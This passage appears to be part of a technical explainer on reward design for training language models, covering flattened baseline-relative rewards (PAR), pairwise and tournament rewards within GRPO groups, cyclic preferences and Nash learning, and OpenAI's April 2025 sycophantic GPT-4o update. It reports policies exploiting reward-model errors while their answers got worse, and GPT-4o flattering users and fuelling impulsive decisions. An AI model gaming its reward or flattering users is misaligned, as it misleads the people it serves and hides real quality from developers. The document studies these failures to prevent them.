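This flattening limits how much a policy gains from the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a paragraph of empty praise adds 2 points to any answer's score. For a policy that is level with the baseline, the praise raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. For one that is already 4 points ahead, it raises the reward only from 0.982 to 0.998, so the policy has little incentive to learn it. But the flattening limits the gain from real improvements too. Correcting a serious factual error might also add 2 points, and the policy that is 4 points ahead would gain just as little from it.

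Flattening is therefore a good idea only if large leads come more often from the reward model's errors than from quality. Fu and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The reward model's estimated win probabilities matched another AI judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 (a lead of 1.4 points) and less well above that.

Flattening also slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it. The answer with the highest score still gets the highest reward, so a policy that trains for long enough may find the exploit. Because the reward is the probability of beating an opponent the policy has already overtaken, it favours reliable answers over risky ones, as with the two programming assistants.

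An earlier method, the contrastive rewards that Wei Shen and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts the fixed answers' average score and leaves out the logistic curve:

reward = r − average of r_ref.

The slope is now 1 however far ahead the policy is, so this reward does not restrain exploitation. But it makes rewards more comparable across prompts, which can reduce noise. If the starting model's answers score around 8 on one prompt and 2 on another, the policy's reward starts near zero on both.

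PAR needs the same subtraction. Without it, training on a prompt whose typical answers score 6 would start on the flat part of the logistic curve. Fu and colleagues found that applying the curve to raw scores worked much worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one fixed answer per prompt. Using ten answers was hardly better than using one.

With a curve whose steepest part came at a lead of 3 points, the policy learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model. A much stronger baseline would presumably also slow early learning, because with a curve steepest at a tie, a policy 4 points behind faces the same slope of 0.018 as one 4 points ahead.

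### How much the flattening helped

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples. They compared each trained policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval's instructions, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and correcting for response length. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
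|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Logarithm of σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score failed badly. One policy trained this way earned more and more reward while its answers got worse. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens".

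The size of PAR's advantage over the raw score depends on the set-up, which penalized the model only very slightly for moving away from its starting point. In a separate test with the raw score, raising that penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Rescaling the score, which keeps it bounded without a baseline, did nearly as well as PAR after one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second pass while PAR's held up. Keeping rewards bounded therefore probably accounts for much of the benefit, and the fixed answers probably add some stability.

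The results also varied between models. On a second dataset, raw-score training collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR remained stable. For Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best version a training run produces. Its main benefit is that it gives developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

PAR helped less with GRPO, the method that compares each reward with others from the same group. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO has no critic, a network that predicts future rewards. Very large rewards can destabilise a critic. Another possible reason is that GRPO partly undoes the flattening. For example, if a group has two answers with leads of 4 and 5 points, their PAR rewards are 0.982 and 0.993, but GRPO turns these into −1 and 1 by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard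 deviation. Leads of 0 and 1 would also become −1 and 1.

### Rivals from the same group

A policy soon becomes better than a fixed set of baseline answers, but its own latest answers improve as it does. GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so a judge can compare them with each other.

One reason to compare answers with a baseline is that answers scored separately tend to get similar scores. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to plan trips and write research reports, which have no single correct answer. As a model improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge might score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. In one example, the judge's scores for the same answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers.

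GRPO then magnifies the noise. If four answers score 0.850, 0.851, 0.852 and 0.853, subtracting their mean and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same four numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained an image generator on scores given to each image separately, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark.

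Their alternative is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

w_i = (number of rivals in the group that image i beats) / (G − 1),

where G is the size of the group. If the judge puts four images in a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help partly because they are more spread out than scores. But GRPO divides by the spread, so these win rates also become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The benefit must come mainly from getting the order right more often and from preventing one extreme score from dominating the group. If four images are equally good and the judge has to pick a winner from each pair, chance will usually produce winners and losers, and GRPO will magnify those differences too. This is a concern because AI judges rarely declare a tie between equally good texts and tend to prefer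 the more assertive one.

### Cheaper ways to rank a group

Comparing every pair is expensive. A group of 16 answers has 120 pairs, and training repeats the process for thousands of prompts.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, pick one answer at random from each group and compare the others with it. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats this temporary baseline and −1 otherwise. Averaged over all possible draws, and ignoring ties, the reward is

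2 × (win rate within the group) − 1,

so the method rewards the same thing as comparing every pair, but with more noise. A middling answer gets 1 or −1 depending on the draw, and if the best answer happens to be the baseline, all the others are losers. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, reduce this problem by drawing a separate random rival for each answer.

*ArenaRL* tested several other formats. One uses the policy's "greedy" answer as the baseline, which the policy writes by always choosing the most probable next word. Another, seeded elimination, uses comparisons with the greedy answer to seed a knockout tournament, so that the best answers don't meet in the early rounds. The table compares both formats with a full round robin, all using groups of eight answers, by how often the resulting travel plans beat plans from strong commercial models.

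| Format | Comparisons per group | All five tasks | Searching for nearby places | Average of the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Greedy answer as baseline | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination is nearly as good as a round robin with half as many comparisons, and that a single greedy baseline loses detail, as a fixed baseline does on a leaderboard. However, the greedy baseline's disadvantage comes entirely from one task with 50 test prompts. On the other four tasks, it did slightly better than seeded elimination and about as well as the round robin, so it may be good enough for many tasks.

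Group size seems to matter at least as much as the format. With seeded elimination, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good answer for the policy to learn from.

### Comparisons against separate scores

*ArenaRL* also reports a win rate of 41.8% for its own method, against 16.4% for ordinary GRPO, which scores each response separately. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge in *ArenaRL* also received the model's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for GRPO received only the final answer.

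A later paper by some of the same researchers allows a better comparison. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with three methods whose judge saw only final answers. The judge calls in the table are for one training step with eight groups of 16 answers.

| Reward | Calls to the judge | Travel planning | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (GRPO) | 128 | 16.4% | 25.2% |
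| One random rival (*Writing-Zero*) | – | 25.8% | 40.1% |
| Every pair (*Pref-GRPO*) | 960 | 32.2% | 47.3% |

Training on comparisons worked much better than training on separate scores, and comparing against several rivals worked better than comparing against one. The research figures understate the difference because they leave out failed attempts. The GRPO model produced a valid report only 17% of the time, compared with 88% and 96% for the other two. The training judge was also one of the two judges in the final test, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. In *ArenaRL*, which used the same pair of judges for testing, AI and human verdicts agreed about 74% of the time.

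*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several knockout tournaments among the eight answers to each prompt. Answers meet in random pairs, and each winner earns a point and advances. The method then converts the points into rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows scores on a benchmark of research reports, where the model scored 32.1 before training.

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
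|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Three knockouts gave the best result after 600 steps and the worst after 1,100. More knockouts should make the rewards more precise, so these swings are probably mostly chance, especially since nearly all the results come from single training runs. Across the ten settings Yang and colleagues tested, including five with larger groups in each match, the average lead over the round robin was only about one point. They stress that their best setting beat it by 6.0 points at the first checkpoint and 4.5 at the second.

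Separate scores also did better here than in *ArenaFlow*. GDPO, which scores each answer on several criteria and normalises each criterion separately, reached 50.7 after 1,100 steps, about the same as the round robin. So a careful scoring scheme can sometimes match comparisons with much less computation.

### An average that never moves

Rewards from within a group can't show whether the policy is improving. In a group of G answers there are G(G − 1)/2 pairs, and each produces one win if there are no ties. Each answer has G − 1 rivals, so the average win rate is

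[G(G − 1)/2] / [G(G − 1)] = 1/2.

This holds whether the answers in a group are excellent or terrible. Ranks have the same property, since every group has one first place and one last place.

Yang and colleagues therefore warn that their reward curve can't show when training has converged, and they judge progress by outside tests. But with PAR, a rising reward at least shows that the reward model scores the new answers higher than the old ones.

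The average reward can also stay flat while the answers get worse. Suppose a judge slightly prefers flattering answers. The more flattering answers in every group win, so the next policy flatters more, but the average reward stays at one half. Under PAR, further flattery would add less and less reward as the policy's lead over the baseline grew. When the compared answers all come from the same policy, there is no such lead, so the slope stays near its maximum of 0.25 and extra flattery raises the reward as much in the thousandth step as in the first.

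Outside tests suggest that these methods produce real improvement. Wei and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, from 77.1 to 82.4, although their reward also included rules about length and planning. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used *Writing-Zero*'s random baseline to train a model to write stories. On 300 new prompts, people preferred its stories 59% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% of the time.

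The storyteller also beat one trained with an ordinary reward model, by 67% to 21%. But that result may have little to do with the random baseline, because the new judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68% of pairs and the ordinary reward model on only 54%, which is not much better than guessing. Li and colleagues did not test their judge with a different choice of opponent.

### Opponents that learn

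Self-play, where a policy trains against its own answers, is harmless if judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But if preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the policy can keep beating its previous answers without improving overall.

Take a chatbot that writes opening lines for speeches. Suppose that 70% of the time, judges prefer a joke to a statistic, a statistic to an anecdote, and an anecdote to a joke, as in rock-paper-scissors. In each round, training maximises the policy's win rate against the previous round's policy, with a penalty of β = 0.1 for moving away from it. The shares then change according to

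new share ∝ old share × exp(win rate / β).

| Round | Jokes | Statistics | Anecdotes | Win rate against the previous round | Win rate against round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 9% | 15% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 53% | 2% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 15% | 1% | 84% | 57% | 55% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 93% | 53% | 55% |
| 5 | 0% | 23% | 77% | 54% | 52% |
| 6 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 59% | 45% |

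Each policy beats the one before it, but the last policy loses to the first. The largest win comes in the same round that the policy falls behind the first one. If training continued, the policy would return to jokes, because jokes beat statistics.

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

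π* = the policy π that maximises min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent beats it more than half the time. Nash averaging applies the same idea to leaderboards. Here the policy uses jokes, statistics and anecdotes equally often, so training a model to beat it brings no further gain.

One way to approach the equilibrium is to average the policies from all the rounds. If the steps are small enough, the average converges even while the individual policies keep circling. This is hard in practice because a developer would have to store many models or train a new one to imitate their average.

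Munos and colleagues instead pull the game towards a fixed reference policy. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the reference policy, which reduces the circling. If round 0 is the reference policy and β is 0.1, the openings settle at about 58% jokes, 17% statistics and 25% anecdotes. This policy beats round 0 only 52% of the time, and a policy that always told anecdotes would beat it 58% of the time. The pull towards the reference policy therefore adds stability but gives up some protection against other opponents. In the researchers' experiments with summaries, training against a blend worked better than training against either the current policy or the original model alone.

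Gokul Swamy and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single policy can play both sides of this game. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several outputs and rewards each by the share of the others that it beats. *Pref-GRPO* later used essentially the same reward for images. Yue Wu and colleagues gave the same name to a related method for language models, based on the update in the example above. In three rounds it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval from about 17% to 28.5%, though the answers also became almost 30% longer. Both win rates were measured outside the game. Within it, the model's win rate against its own answers would have been 50% throughout.

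Equilibrium methods protect better against circular preferences than against bad judgment. If a judge prefers flattery to every alternative, the equilibrium is to flatter every time. True cycles were also rare when researchers checked a strong AI judge, so avoiding them may matter less in practice than having a judge that is hard to fool. But these methods are also useful when many people's votes are pooled, because pooling can produce a cycle even if each person ranks the answers consistently.

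### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

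The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, results had looked good in both automatic tests and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

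Most of this was a problem with the signal. A thumbs-up rates one answer, so the user compares that answer with whatever they expected or hoped to hear. Someone pleased to be told their business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up whatever the baseline. Comparing against an older model in the A/B tests might not have helped either. If users liked the flattering version more than the previous one, they might well have liked it more than the original GPT-4o too.

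The choice of baseline probably contributed in two ways. First, the A/B tests measured whether people preferred the new version to the old one, which can't show whether the new version flatters too much. Second, OpenAI reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Each was tested against a model without the other changes, so a small increase in flattery from each could go unnoticed until the changes were combined. The expert testers, who could compare the finished model with their own idea of good behaviour, were the ones who noticed.

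### Small wins that do not add up

Many companies release a new model version every few months and check that it beats the previous one. If judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and these gaps add up. After six such wins, the latest version should be 1.2 points ahead of the first and beat it 77% of the time.

The speech openings show how wrong this can be. If the six rounds are treated as six releases, their win rates over their predecessors, from 53% to 59%, also imply that the last should beat the first 77% of the time, but it wins only 45%. Real preferences are unlikely to be this circular, but a milder version is easy to imagine. If each release is a little warmer and a little less accurate, users may notice the warmth at once but miss each small loss of accuracy. The accumulated errors could be obvious when the latest release is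 compared with the first.

Luck can also make a model appear to improve, as it can when companies test many variants on Arena. Suppose a company tests five candidates against its current model, with 1,000 votes each, and releases the one with the highest win rate. If all five are only as good as the current model, the winner will still get 51.8% of its votes on average. After six such releases, the formula would give the latest version a win rate of about 61% against the first, even though the model hadn't improved.

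Comparing new versions with a fixed old one reveals both problems. In the table of speech openings, the win rate against the previous round is always above 50%, while the win rate against round 0 stalls at 55% and then falls. The lucky releases would score about 50% in a new test against the original model. Stored answers from the old version are enough, as long as the same judges compare them with the new answers now, since judges' standards can drift.

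Before the old version becomes too weak to distinguish between new releases, the developer can add a newer fixed version and compare releases against both for a while. If the judges like flattery, comparing against an old version won't correct that, but it does provide a reference point for more specific tests. For example, a developer could ask the old version and a new release to assess the same hundred bad business plans and count how often each tells the user that the plan is bad.
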